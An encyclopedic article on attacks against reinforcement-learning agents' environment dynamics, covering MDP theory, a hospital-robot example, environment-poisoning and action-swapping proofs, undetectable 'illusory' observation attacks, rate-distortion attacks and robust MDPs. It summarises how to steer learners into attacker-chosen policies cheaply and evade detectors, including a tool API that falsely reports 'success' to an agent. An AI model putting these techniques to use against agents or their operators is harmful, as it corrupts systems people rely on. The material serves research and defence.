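# Attacks on an Agent's Environment Dynamics

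## What it means to attack an environment's dynamics

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes part of what follows. It may steer a robot, restock a warehouse or call software tools for someone. It depends on its surroundings responding in regular ways. For example, braking slows the vehicle, and a payment order moves money to the account it names. An attack on the environment's dynamics deliberately breaks such regularities. The attacker changes what the agent's actions lead to, but doesn't tamper with the agent's own program. The change can be made in the world, in the simulator where the agent trains, or in the stored records it learns from.

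The subject developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers first worried about what agents see, because image classifiers had already proved easy to fool with small changes to a picture. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) gave an early overview of the possible attacks. Of the twelve in its summary, ten tamper with observations, one with actions and one with dynamics. The dynamics attack is the only one it marks as something an attacker could apply physically, for example by changing a road surface or the distribution of mass in a robot's body.

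### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory models an agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the number the agent receives for that step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything in the past that still matters.

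A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of conduct, the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The transition function weights the value of each possible next state in the sum, so an attacker can lower a policy's value by moving probability from good next states to bad ones, without changing any rewards. Because the value appears on both sides of the equation, lowering it at one state also lowers it at every state from which the agent might reach that state. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, name two settings where tampering with transitions is more natural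 than tampering with rewards: inventory management, where supply and demand drive the changes of state, and conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far.

Few agents see the state itself. A robot, for example, must work out where it is from camera images and wheel counts. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls the sequence of true states the core process and the sequence of observations the observation process. An attacker can alter either one, and much of the difficulty of the subject arises because the agent sees only the observation process.

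False dynamics harm both model-free and model-based agents, but in different ways. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to high reward without explicitly predicting the next state, while a model-based agent plans or trains with a world model, a learned predictor of the next state. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) analyzes both cases. The model-based victim perceives a false transition function and plans correctly for it, while the model-free victim, trained in the same poisoned environment, directly learns the policy that would be best there. A model-based agent has the advantage that it can check its predictions against what it observes. Most detectors of unexpected dynamics use the residual, which is the gap between the predicted next state and the observed one.

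### One robot, several points of attack

Suppose a robot carries medicine through a hospital. Its odometer, a small free-running wheel, measures the distance covered, and the robot has learned that a certain motor command moves it two metres forward.

Suppose a robot is commanded to drive two metres down a corridor. An attacker can make it record only one metre in several ways. If the attacker pours oil on the floor, the drive wheels slip, the robot covers one metre, and the odometer reads one. If the attacker alters the odometer instead, the robot covers two metres but the odometer reads one. The attacker can also intercept the motor command and halve it before it reaches the wheels, so that the robot covers one metre and the odometer reads one. Finally, the attacker can wait until the robot has covered two metres and the odometer has read two, then change the log entry to one, so that the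 next round of training uses a false record of what the command does.

Software agents face similar tampering. Suppose an agent pays a supplier through an API, an interface that lets one program request actions from another. The service sends the money to a stranger but returns "success". This response, called the tool return, is the agent's only information about what happened.

A working test separates these cases: would a truthful sensor, pointed at the thing in question, report the altered event?

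| Event | What a truthful sensor would show | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the floor | One metre covered, as the robot read | Dynamics attack |
| Motor command halved on its way | One metre covered, as the robot read | Dynamics attack, through the action channel |
| Odometer shifted | Two metres covered, against the reading | Observation attack |
| Log edited at night | Two metres covered, and the live reading agreed | Transition-record attack |
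| API pays a stranger and returns "success" | The money in the wrong account, against the tool return | Dynamics attack joined to a false observation |

The payment case gets two answers because it contains two acts. The service sent the money to a stranger, which a bank statement would show, and then returned a result that hid this. Either act could occur alone. If the service had paid the stranger and returned the stranger's name, it would be purely a dynamics attack, and far less dangerous if the agent checks what the tool returns.

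In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction formally. Altering the observation function doesn't change the true state, and it affects later states only if it changes the agent's action. Altering the transition function changes the next state directly, and with it the rest of the run. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes observation attacks similarly. The true next state still follows the original transition function, given an action the agent chose from a false observation.

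Researchers disagree about whether tampering with an agent's actions counts as an attack on dynamics. Xiao and colleagues list actions as a separate target. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), does the same, listing five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Schott and colleagues classify action tampering as a change of dynamics, because the action that the agent chose no longer has its usual effect. The truthful sensor test gives the same classification. Schott and colleagues add that an attacker who can only swap one action for another can only cause what some action would have caused. For example, no altered motor command will make the hospital robot slide sideways, but oil might.

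The timing of an attack also matters within a single step. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the action, and the agent receives the reward. An attacker can intervene at each of them, and can change the state either before the agent observes it or after the agent has chosen its action. If someone moves a trolley into the corridor before the robot looks, the robot can steer round it, but if the trolley arrives between the robot's decision and its movement, the robot acts on a state that no longer exists.

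### Why the boundary blurs

The test needs an accurate sensor, which the agent may not have. The agent has only its history, the sequence of its actions and observations. In three of the robot's four cases, it commands a move of two metres and then gets a reading of one, so the history and the one-metre residual are the same. The right response still depends on the cause. If the oily floor left the robot a metre short, it should drive on, but if the odometer has been shifted, it has already arrived and another metre might take it into the stairwell.

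Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, prove that tampering with the execution of actions can reproduce any edit of the recorded actions, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. Suppose the robot drives straight on at a junction and reaches the loading bay, and an attacker then changes the stored action to "left". The log now pairs "left" with the loading bay. If the robot instead chooses left and an attacker swaps the motor command for "straight on", the software stores the same row, and a learner draws the same false lesson from it. The physical events are different, since the robot went where it meant to go only in the first case. The edit to the log is also easier to catch because, as Sun and colleagues note, the learner chose its own actions and can compare them with the log.

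Other attacks deliberately change the environment to reproduce the effect of an observation attack. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a method that first computes a false observation, as an observation attack would, and then modifies the environment until its true state produces nearly that observation. The agent receives almost the same input either way, but in the second case the input is accurate. Conversely, Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the victim learn a false transition function without altering the environment, merely by shuffling the labels of the observed states throughout training.

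How far can such ambiguity go? Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, gives a definition. Two environments $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ with the same actions and observations are equivalent if

$$\mu(h' \mid h, \pi) = \mu^*(h' \mid h, \pi)$$

for all histories $h$ and $h'$ and every policy $\pi$. No behaviour, however inquisitive, will tell an agent which of the two it inhabits. Armstrong proves that every POMDP has such a twin, for any finite number of turns, in which nothing random happens after the start: the transition and observation functions are deterministic, and all the uncertainty sits in the initial state. A floor that is slippery at random on each step has as its twin a perfectly predictable floor with a hidden list of slips, drawn up before the robot set out. Armstrong was writing about learning and had no attacker in mind,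 but the result bears on attribution. An agent may establish that its actions no longer have their usual results. It cannot in general establish, by acting and looking, which part of the machinery someone has changed.

That definition is strict, because it quantifies over every policy. A working agent follows one policy, and this makes confusion easier. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study environments whose response can depend on the past, and they ask when data from a fixed policy can separate two candidate models $M$ and $M'$. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the prior weights on the models, and $L_M(h)$ the probability that $M$ assigns to the observations in history $h$, given the actions. If the two models agree on every history that the policy can generate, then

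$$\frac{w\,L_M(h)}{w'\,L_{M'}(h)} = \frac{w}{w'}$$

because the likelihoods cancel. The odds stay where they began, whether the agent collects ten observations or ten billion. Their example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. In one model lateness persists into the next period and in the other it does not, and the two agree about every shipment that the planner's rule ever sends. A single shipment just after a late one would put the question to the test.

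An agent can visit every state and still not escape this trap. Murjani and Patel show this with a small maze in which the agent can wait or run. One model of the maze stores a cue that the agent saw at the start, and the other does not. An agent that always waits reaches each of the first model's two memory states with probability one half, but it cannot tell which model is correct because only running reveals the difference. They verified both results in the proof checker Lean and provide an algorithm that finds such blind spots and identifies the missing experiment.

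The theorem is about an agent's ignorance when no one is deceiving it, but an attacker can exploit the same gap in its knowledge. If the attacker changes only the consequences of actions the agent doesn't take, the change won't affect the agent's history. It also won't harm the agent until the agent tries one of those actions, perhaps in an emergency.

The attacks described so far are mostly hard to tell from one another, but the agent can still detect that something is wrong. An attack that the agent cannot distinguish from no attack is worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues construct one using false observations. In their smallest example, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim observes the state and then picks one of two actions. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim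 then sees the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third, and can notice. A more careful attacker always lies in the first state and lies half of the time in the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, as it would without an attack, and earns 1/6 on average. No statistical test on the victim's observations can detect this attack better than guessing, and the residuals of even a perfect world model would look normal.

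All these equivalences depend on what the agent can observe. With a camera on the hospital ceiling, the agent could tell the oily floor from the shifted odometer, if the attacker could not tamper with the camera too.

### What the attacker can do, know and want

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker that a proof or experiment starts from. Results in this field depend heavily on the threat model, and two papers can both report a successful attack on dynamics while assuming very different attackers.

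The main distinction is whether an attack happens during training or at run time. An attack during training changes the policy itself, so the damage continues after the tampering stops. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze where someone has placed an extra piece. At test time the extra piece is gone, but the mouse still heads for where it was. Rakhsha and colleagues use the term environment poisoning for tampering with rewards or transitions during training so that the agent learns the policy the attacker wants. At run time the policy is already fixed, so an attack has to cause bad outcomes while the agent is running, without changing the policy.

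Attacks during training also differ in whether the victim plans in a finished, poisoned model of the world or learns by interacting while the attacker interferes. The attacker can work out the whole attack in advance against a planner, but against a learner it must act before the later data exist, because those data depend on what the victim does next.

Papers usually use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows about the agent. A white-box attacker, for example, knows the policy network and its parameters. For attacks on dynamics, knowledge of the environment matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues distinguish an omniscient attacker, who knows both the MDP and the learner, from a monitoring attacker, who knows only the learner, and a tapping attacker, who only observes the interactions between the learner and its environment. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues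 fits none of these categories. It knows the true rewards and transitions exactly but doesn't know the victim's algorithm, and assumes only that the victim will optimise competently. Exact knowledge of the environment is a strong assumption. It is realistic for an attacker who owns the simulator, but not for a stranger with a can of oil in a hospital.

Attackers also differ in whether they know the defences. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* assumes such an attacker, with access to the victim's policy, all deployed defences and the true state in real time. The victim may also know about the attack. In the setting of Lu and colleagues, it knows that an attack is under way and how likely the attacker is to pick each false transition function.

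Physical constraints and the need to avoid detection both limit what an attacker can change. McMahan and colleagues represent these limits as a set of feasible manipulations, which may depend on everything that has happened so far in the current step. For example, an attacker might be able to alter a motor command only while the robot is within radio range, or only by an amount small enough to be mistaken for wear.

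Budgets measure or limit the attacker's effort. Sun and colleagues limit how many rounds of training the attacker may poison and how much it may change in any round. Rakhsha and colleagues add up, for each state and action, how much the attacker has changed the probabilities of the next states. The usual measure of effort against a planner is the largest of these sums across all states and actions, but they consider the total over time more relevant for a learner.

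Neither measure tracks harm very well, because the same perturbation matters more in some places than in others. A small budget is therefore weak evidence that an attack is mild. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent in open ground can recover from strong perturbations of its observations or its dynamics, but on the bridge, full corruption of either makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training.

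Finally, attackers differ in their aims. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, an attacker who only wants the victim to fail receives $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$. An attacker with a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, the behaviour it wants the agent to adopt, receives 1 each time the victim's action matches $\pi^{\dagger}(s)$ and 0 otherwise. The first attacker might stop the hospital robot from delivering medicine, while the second might make it reliably deliver medicine to the wrong door. Sun and colleagues argue that for an attacker who does not know the environment, causing failure is usually harder than imposing a target policy. The attacker must first find the worst behaviour, which is as hard as the agent's own learning problem, and then steer the victim towards it.

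## Proofs of what an attacker can make a learner do

An attacker with a target policy has to change the environment enough to make that policy the agent's best choice. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) works out the smallest change that does this. It extends their earlier paper on environment poisoning, which treated attacks on rewards and attacks on transitions separately, by allowing both at once.

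### The smallest change that works

The attacker starts from the true environment $\bar M$, with rewards $\bar R$ and transitions $\bar P$. It looks for a poisoned environment $\hat M$ in which the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ beats every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. A policy's score $\rho$ is its long-run average reward per step or, when later rewards count for less, its discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The attacker's problem is

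$$\min_{\hat R,\hat P}\ \text{Cost}(\hat M,\bar M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi^{\dagger},\hat M)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,\hat M)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } \pi\neq\pi^{\dagger}$$

Changing one state-action pair costs $C_r\,|\hat R-\bar R| + C_p\sum_{s'}|\hat P-\bar P|$, where $C_r$ and $C_p$ weight the changes to rewards and transitions. The total cost is either the largest of these costs or some combination of them all. The attacker also cannot reduce any transition probability below a small fixed fraction of its original value, which ensures that every policy still visits every state, as the proofs require.

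Written this way, the problem has one constraint for every rival policy. An environment with 100 states and two actions has more than $10^{30}$ policies, too many to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target policy's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, and there are 100 of these in this example.

Suppose the target policy scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than each of its neighbours. Then in every state, taking a different action once and returning to the target policy is worse than never leaving it, so by a standard result of dynamic programming the target is the unique best policy. Now consider a rival that differs from the target in five states. Because the target is better, in at least one of those states, switching the rival to the target's action doesn't lower its score. After that switch the rival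 differs in four states, and the same step can be repeated until it differs in one. The resulting policy is a neighbour, so it trails the target by at least $\varepsilon$. The original rival scores no higher than this neighbour, so it must also trail the target by at least $\varepsilon$.

To make a neighbour lose, the attacker makes its one different action less valuable. Apart from a constant, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards is

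$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under the target policy. Suppose the action can lead to two states whose values differ by 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the attacker moves 0.3 of probability from the better state to the worse one, the action's value falls by $0.9\times0.3\times10 = 2.7$. The total change in probability is 0.6, because one state loses 0.3 and the other gains it.

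The attacker could also subtract 2.7 from the action's reward. In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues weight the penalty for changing rewards by $C_r=3$ and the penalty for changing transitions by $C_p=1$, so the reward change would incur a penalty of 8.1 and the transition change 0.6. Changing transitions incurs the smaller penalty whenever the two next states differ in value by more than $2C_p/(\gamma C_r)$, about 0.74 here. Attacks on transitions therefore incur little penalty in places where a small slip separates a very good outcome from a very bad one, such as a corridor beside a stairwell.

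How far an action's value has to fall depends on how often the agent would use it. If $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that a neighbour spends in the state where it differs, then

$$\rho(\pi^{\dagger})-\rho(\text{neighbour}) = \mu(s)\,\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the margin is 0.1 and the neighbouring policy spends a tenth of its time in a state, an action there must have a value 1 lower than the target's action. The attacker must make larger changes in rarely visited states.

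### Why transitions can fall short

Rewards have no floor in this model, so a reward attack is always feasible: the attacker can subtract enough from the reward of every rival action. A dynamics attack is more limited, because it can only redirect the agent among existing states. Once nearly all of an action's probability leads to the worst state, the action can't get much worse. If every reward is the same, every policy has the same score whatever the transitions are, so no dynamics attack can create a margin. If all the rewards lie in a band narrower than $\varepsilon$, no dynamics attack can create a margin of $\varepsilon$, since a policy's score is an average of rewards.

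In their earlier paper, Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a transition-only attack to exist. Their construction redirects rival actions that need weakening to a sink, the state with the lowest value under the target policy. This works if, in each affected state, following the target is better than falling into the sink by at least roughly $\varepsilon(1+D)$, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. Travel time matters because an agent sent to a remote sink takes a while to return, so it spends less of its time in the state where it deviated, and each deviation must do more harm to produce the same margin. A transition-only attack may still exist where the condition fails.

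Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the experimenters varied the reward of the fourth. The target policy always goes right. The extended version, which used a discount factor of 0.99, found no transition-only attack for margins above 0.75. Attacks that could change rewards always succeeded, but they needed larger changes as the margin grew. Attacks that combined reward and transition changes could succeed with much smaller changes than attacks that used either alone. The first paper, which scored policies by average reward, found no transition-only attack above 0.85. Both limits come from an approximate search, so they don't prove that no attacks exist at larger margins.

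The search is approximate because the transition problem is hard to solve exactly. When only rewards change, the attacker can calculate in advance how much time each policy spends in each state, and all the constraints are linear. When transitions change, those shares of time change too, and the constraints multiply unknowns by each other. Rakhsha and colleagues generated a pool of altered transition functions and solved an easier problem for each. Lengthening the chain gave these run times, in seconds:

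| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 20 states | 50 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 46.02 | 126.97 |
| Both | 8.35 | 42.45 | 116.01 | 273.20 |
| Both, but only for actions outside the target policy | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Two minutes of computing does not protect the learner, and an attacker can avoid most of it by using the method in the last row. If the attacker changes nothing about the actions the target policy takes, the values and travel times under that policy stay fixed. The constraints then become linear, and the problem splits into a small separate problem for each rival action. However, this method requires larger changes to the environment.

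Reward attacks are also not guaranteed to work when a system only accepts rewards within a fixed range, as many do. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing rewards alone fails for some environments and target policies. They consider attackers who don't tamper when the learner takes the target policy's action, because otherwise the total amount of tampering would grow each time the learner followed that policy.

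A two-step task shows how this can happen. Suppose the target action gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state where the agent earns 0.1. The rival action leads to a state where the agent earns 0.9 by following the target policy. Even if the attacker lowers the rival action's immediate reward to 0, that action still earns 0.9 in total, compared with 0.3 for the target action. To make the target action the better choice, the attacker needs control over where the rival action leads.

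Swapping the learner's actions can also fail on its own. If the target action is the worst one available, no swap can make another action look worse. Rangi and colleagues therefore combine action swaps with false rewards. Whenever the learner disobeys, their attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the two-step task, disobeying brings 0 and then 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 for obeying.

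Some environments resist reward poisoning even when the learner has no special defences. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a known list of features. Two actions with similar features must then have similar rewards, so the attacker can't lower one without affecting the other. The paper gives an exact test for vulnerability, which solves a convex optimisation problem to find the largest margin $\varepsilon^{*}$ that the attacker can create without changing the rewards of the target's actions. If $\varepsilon^{*}$ is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner while changing rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, no attack that small works against every no-regret learner.

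In experiments on learned linear approximations of three standard control tasks, attacks reached the attacker's goal in 97 to 100% of the cases where the test predicted vulnerability, and failed in 88 to 93% of those where it predicted robustness. The predictions apply to the approximations and aren't guaranteed to hold for the original tasks. For transition attacks, the condition of Rakhsha and colleagues is weaker, since it can confirm that an attack exists but can't rule one out.

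### Why good learners are cheap to steer

When an attacker targets a learner, every step it falsifies adds to the total size of the attack. The standard measure of a learner's performance is regret, the reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

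The online attack of Rakhsha and colleagues turns this strength against the learner. The attacker first computes a poisoned environment $\hat M$ that differs from the real one only for actions outside the target policy. Then it watches. When the learner takes the target's action, the attacker does nothing. When the learner takes any other action, the attacker draws the reward and the next state from $\hat M$. Since obedient steps are the same in both environments, all the learner's experience fits $\hat M$, where the target policy is best by $\varepsilon$. Each deviation costs the learner regret, so it must deviate less and less often:

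$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{deviations in }T\text{ steps}]}{T}\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb E[\text{Regret}(T,\hat M)]+2\max_s|V(s)|\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target policy, and $V$ is the target policy's value in the poisoned environment. This bound applies to learners that maximise average reward, and a similar result covers discounted reward.

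The attacker incurs a cost only when the learner deviates, so its average cost also goes to zero. Suppose the number of deviations is $\sqrt{T}$ and each costs the attacker 0.6, as in the example above. After 10,000 steps the learner has deviated 100 times, for an average cost of 0.006 per step. After a million steps it has deviated 1,000 times, and the average is 0.0006. The total cost has still risen from 60 to 600, and the attacker has to keep tampering, because a learner that occasionally tries other actions would discover their true consequences once the tampering stopped.

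The attack that takes the least effort against a planner can take much more against a learner. If the poisoned environment also changes the effects of the target policy's actions, the attacker has to keep falsifying steps forever, even when the learner follows that policy. In the simulations, the total effort this attack required grew in proportion to time.

The simulations also compared two learners. With UCRL, which has a no-regret guarantee, the deviations and the attacker's average cost both kept falling. With Q-learning, a common algorithm that here took a random action with probability 0.001 at every step, both levelled off because the random deviations never stopped. A learner that is worse at settling on the best policy therefore makes the attacker's average cost slightly higher.

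The theorem does not establish how soon the attack starts to require little effort. For UCRL, Rakhsha and colleagues quote a regret bound of $34\,d\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/q)}$, where $q$ is the allowed probability of failure and $d$ measures how long it takes to travel between states. With four states, two actions, $d=1$ and $q=0.05$, this exceeds $T$ until about 600,000 steps. Until then the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and the evidence for quick control comes from the simulations. The argument also assumes that the learner treats its feedback as genuine, but some algorithms have regret guarantees designed for corrupted feedback.

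### Attackers who do not know the environment

Sun and colleagues object that attackers rarely know the environment as exactly as Rakhsha and colleagues assume, because real environments are usually unknown or too complex to write down. They also object that such an attacker needs the power to alter the environment.

The first objection is now much weaker. The combined attack of Rangi and colleagues needs no model of the environment, because the attacker only has to know which action it wants the learner to take. Against any learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate, the number of swapped actions and the amount of falsified reward both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. No attack can succeed against all such learners with less tampering, because one corruption-tolerant algorithm would defeat it. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021)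 also assumes an attacker without prior knowledge, who hijacks the link between agent and environment and sees only the states, actions and rewards that pass along it.

An attacker can also use its victims to explore an unknown environment. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker faces many learners in the same environment. It first gives them rewards that make them visit every state and action often enough for it to estimate the rewards and transitions. It then attacks almost as if it had known both from the start. Its average cost goes to zero as both the number of learners and the length of training grow.

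When there is only one learner and the attacker controls only rewards, a lack of prior knowledge can lead to a higher attack cost. For the attacker without prior knowledge in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the bound on total attack cost grows as $T^{3/4}$ and holds only under extra conditions on the learner and on which states it can reach. When their procedure reports that it can't attack, it has only failed to certify an attack with the data it had.

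McMahan and colleagues reach a more general result for victims whose policy is already fixed. To the attacker, the victim and its world together form an ordinary environment. The attacker's state is whatever has happened so far in the current step, its actions are the manipulations open to it, and its reward reflects its goal for the attack. The best attack is then the best policy in this larger MDP, which they call a meta-MDP. The result covers attacks on the true state as well as on observations, actions and rewards.

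If the rewards take finitely many values, the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the number of those values and the size of the original environment. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can therefore find the best attack efficiently with standard planning methods. An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack with standard reinforcement learning, but it has to practise on the victim, and its early attempts may be clumsy enough to be noticed.

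The second objection, about the power to alter the environment, still applies. The theorems measure how much probabilities change, not how hard it is to change them. In the online attack on transitions, the attacker must be able to choose the next state whenever the learner takes an action the attacker doesn't want. A cost of 0.6 is little evidence that anyone could do that outside a simulator.

### False dynamics that carry no information

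The attacks so far also assume that the victim trusts what it learns. A victim who knows the attacker's method may be able to undo its effect. For example, if the attacker always shows transition function 2 when the true one is 1, and 1 when the true one is 2, the victim can plan for whichever function it isn't shown.

Lu and colleagues designed an attack that survives this kind of knowledge. The true transition function $X$ comes from a finite list, and the victim knows how likely each entry is. Before training starts, the attacker draws a false transition function $Y$ with probability $P(Y\mid X)$, and the victim trains in it. The victim even knows these probabilities, but it doesn't know the outcome of the draw. The attacker solves

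$$\min_{P(Y\mid X)}\ I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(X\to Y)]\le B$$

where $C$ is the cost of replacing one function with another and $B$ is the budget. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the victim can learn about the truth from what it sees, and at zero it learns nothing. Lu and colleagues call this a rate-distortion attack, after the branch of information theory that studies how little information a signal can carry under a limit on distortion.

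Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the victim's regret, which in this setting means the expected loss in value at the worst starting state. It assumes that each possible $X$ has a different best policy, and that any other policy loses more than $\epsilon$ in value. (This $\epsilon$ is a property of the environment, unlike the attacker's chosen margin $\varepsilon$.) Then

$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \epsilon\,P_e$$

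where $P_e$ is the error rate of the best possible method for guessing $X$ from $Y$. The reason is simple. The victim's choice of policy amounts to a guess about the truth, since each transition function has its own best policy. Whenever the guess is wrong, the policy is wrong and costs at least $\epsilon$. No victim can guess wrong less often than the best guesser.

Lu and colleagues use Fano's inequality to convert the victim's remaining uncertainty into a lower bound on $P_e$, the probability that it picks the wrong transition function. The simplified form is $P_e \ge (H(X\mid Y)-1)/\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of possible transition functions and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely functions and an uninformative attack, the remaining uncertainty is exactly 1 bit, so this bound is zero. The full inequality in their theorem gives about 0.23.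 Neither is needed in this case, because a victim choosing between two equally likely functions without evidence is wrong half the time, so $P_e = 1/2$.

Lu and colleagues' numerical example has this form, with three states, three actions and two transition functions that differ in what each action does. The agent does best by reaching the third state and staying there, which earns 0.95 per step, but the action that keeps it there depends on which transition function is true. With a discount factor of 0.9, they report a regret of 3.84, or 44.3% of the optimal value. In this example $\epsilon$ is about 0.77, so the theorem's lower bound on regret is only 0.39.

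The reported values come from a calculation that stopped before it converged. They imply that staying in the third state forever is worth about 8.7, but it is worth $0.95/(1-0.9)=9.5$. Solving the example exactly gives a regret of 4.2, which is still 44% of the optimum.

The attacker can hide the truth with randomness or by showing the same false world every time. In a version of the example with a budget, making function 1 look like function 2 uses 1.5 units, and the reverse uses 2. Always showing function 2 uses 0.75 units on average and reveals nothing, while choosing by a fair coin uses 0.875. The victim can reverse a fixed rule only if the rule makes different functions look different. Lu and colleagues found that regret reached its maximum at a budget of 0.711, which is less than 0.75, so the attacker doesn't need to remove all the information.

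This kind of uncertainty also leaves the victim without a clear best plan. In a two-state example, Lu and colleagues show that the policies with the highest expected value from the first state differ from those with the highest expected value from the second. The first group has expected values of 4.65 and 5.17 from the two states, and the second has 1.41 and 5.89. With a single known transition function, some policy is always best from every state.

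Shuffling the state labels, as described earlier, produces such false dynamics even if the attacker doesn't know the transition function. The attacker only has to pick a permutation at random and keep using it. With three states there are six permutations. If the victim initially considers all six relabelled versions of the world equally likely, it can't work out which one is true from the transitions it records. This is a strong condition, and a robot that already has a reliable floor plan doesn't meet it.

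The construction also leaks information about the true states, because the attacker changes the recorded states but not the rewards. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, every reward lies between 1.0 and 1.3 in the first state, between 2.0 and 2.3 in the second, and between 3.0 and 3.3 in the third. A victim who knows the reward table can infer the true state from each reward and undo the permutation. To prevent this, the attacker would have to falsify the rewards too.

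The "invincible" attack depends most on the victim never seeing clean data. Lu and colleagues assume that the victim settles on a policy during training and doesn't revise it when it meets the real environment. In their three-state example, every action leads to a different state under each of the two transition functions, so one clean transition is enough to identify the real one.

Suppose the victim starts in the third state and tries the action that would keep it there under function 1. If function 2 is true, the victim earns 0.2 and lands in the second state, but this reveals which function is true, so it can go straight back. Its total value is $0.2+0.9\times8.7=8.03$ instead of 9.5. Since this happens half the time, the expected loss is about 0.74, compared with 4.2 for a victim that can't revise its policy.

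## Guarantees for planners and learners when the dynamics are corrupted

The victims described so far mostly trusted the dynamics they saw, but an agent can also prepare for false dynamics. A planner can look for a policy that does acceptably under every transition function it thinks possible. A learner can widen its margins of error so that a limited number of false transitions won't mislead it for long. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, and these guarantees don't require the agent to notice an attack.

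### Planning for the worst transition function

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of them, $\mathcal P$, known as the uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V^{\pi,P}(s_0)$$

Here $V^{\pi,P}(s_0)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the starting state when the transition function is $P$. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces it to 1973.

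The standard method assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. If $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$, the best worst-case value obeys the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

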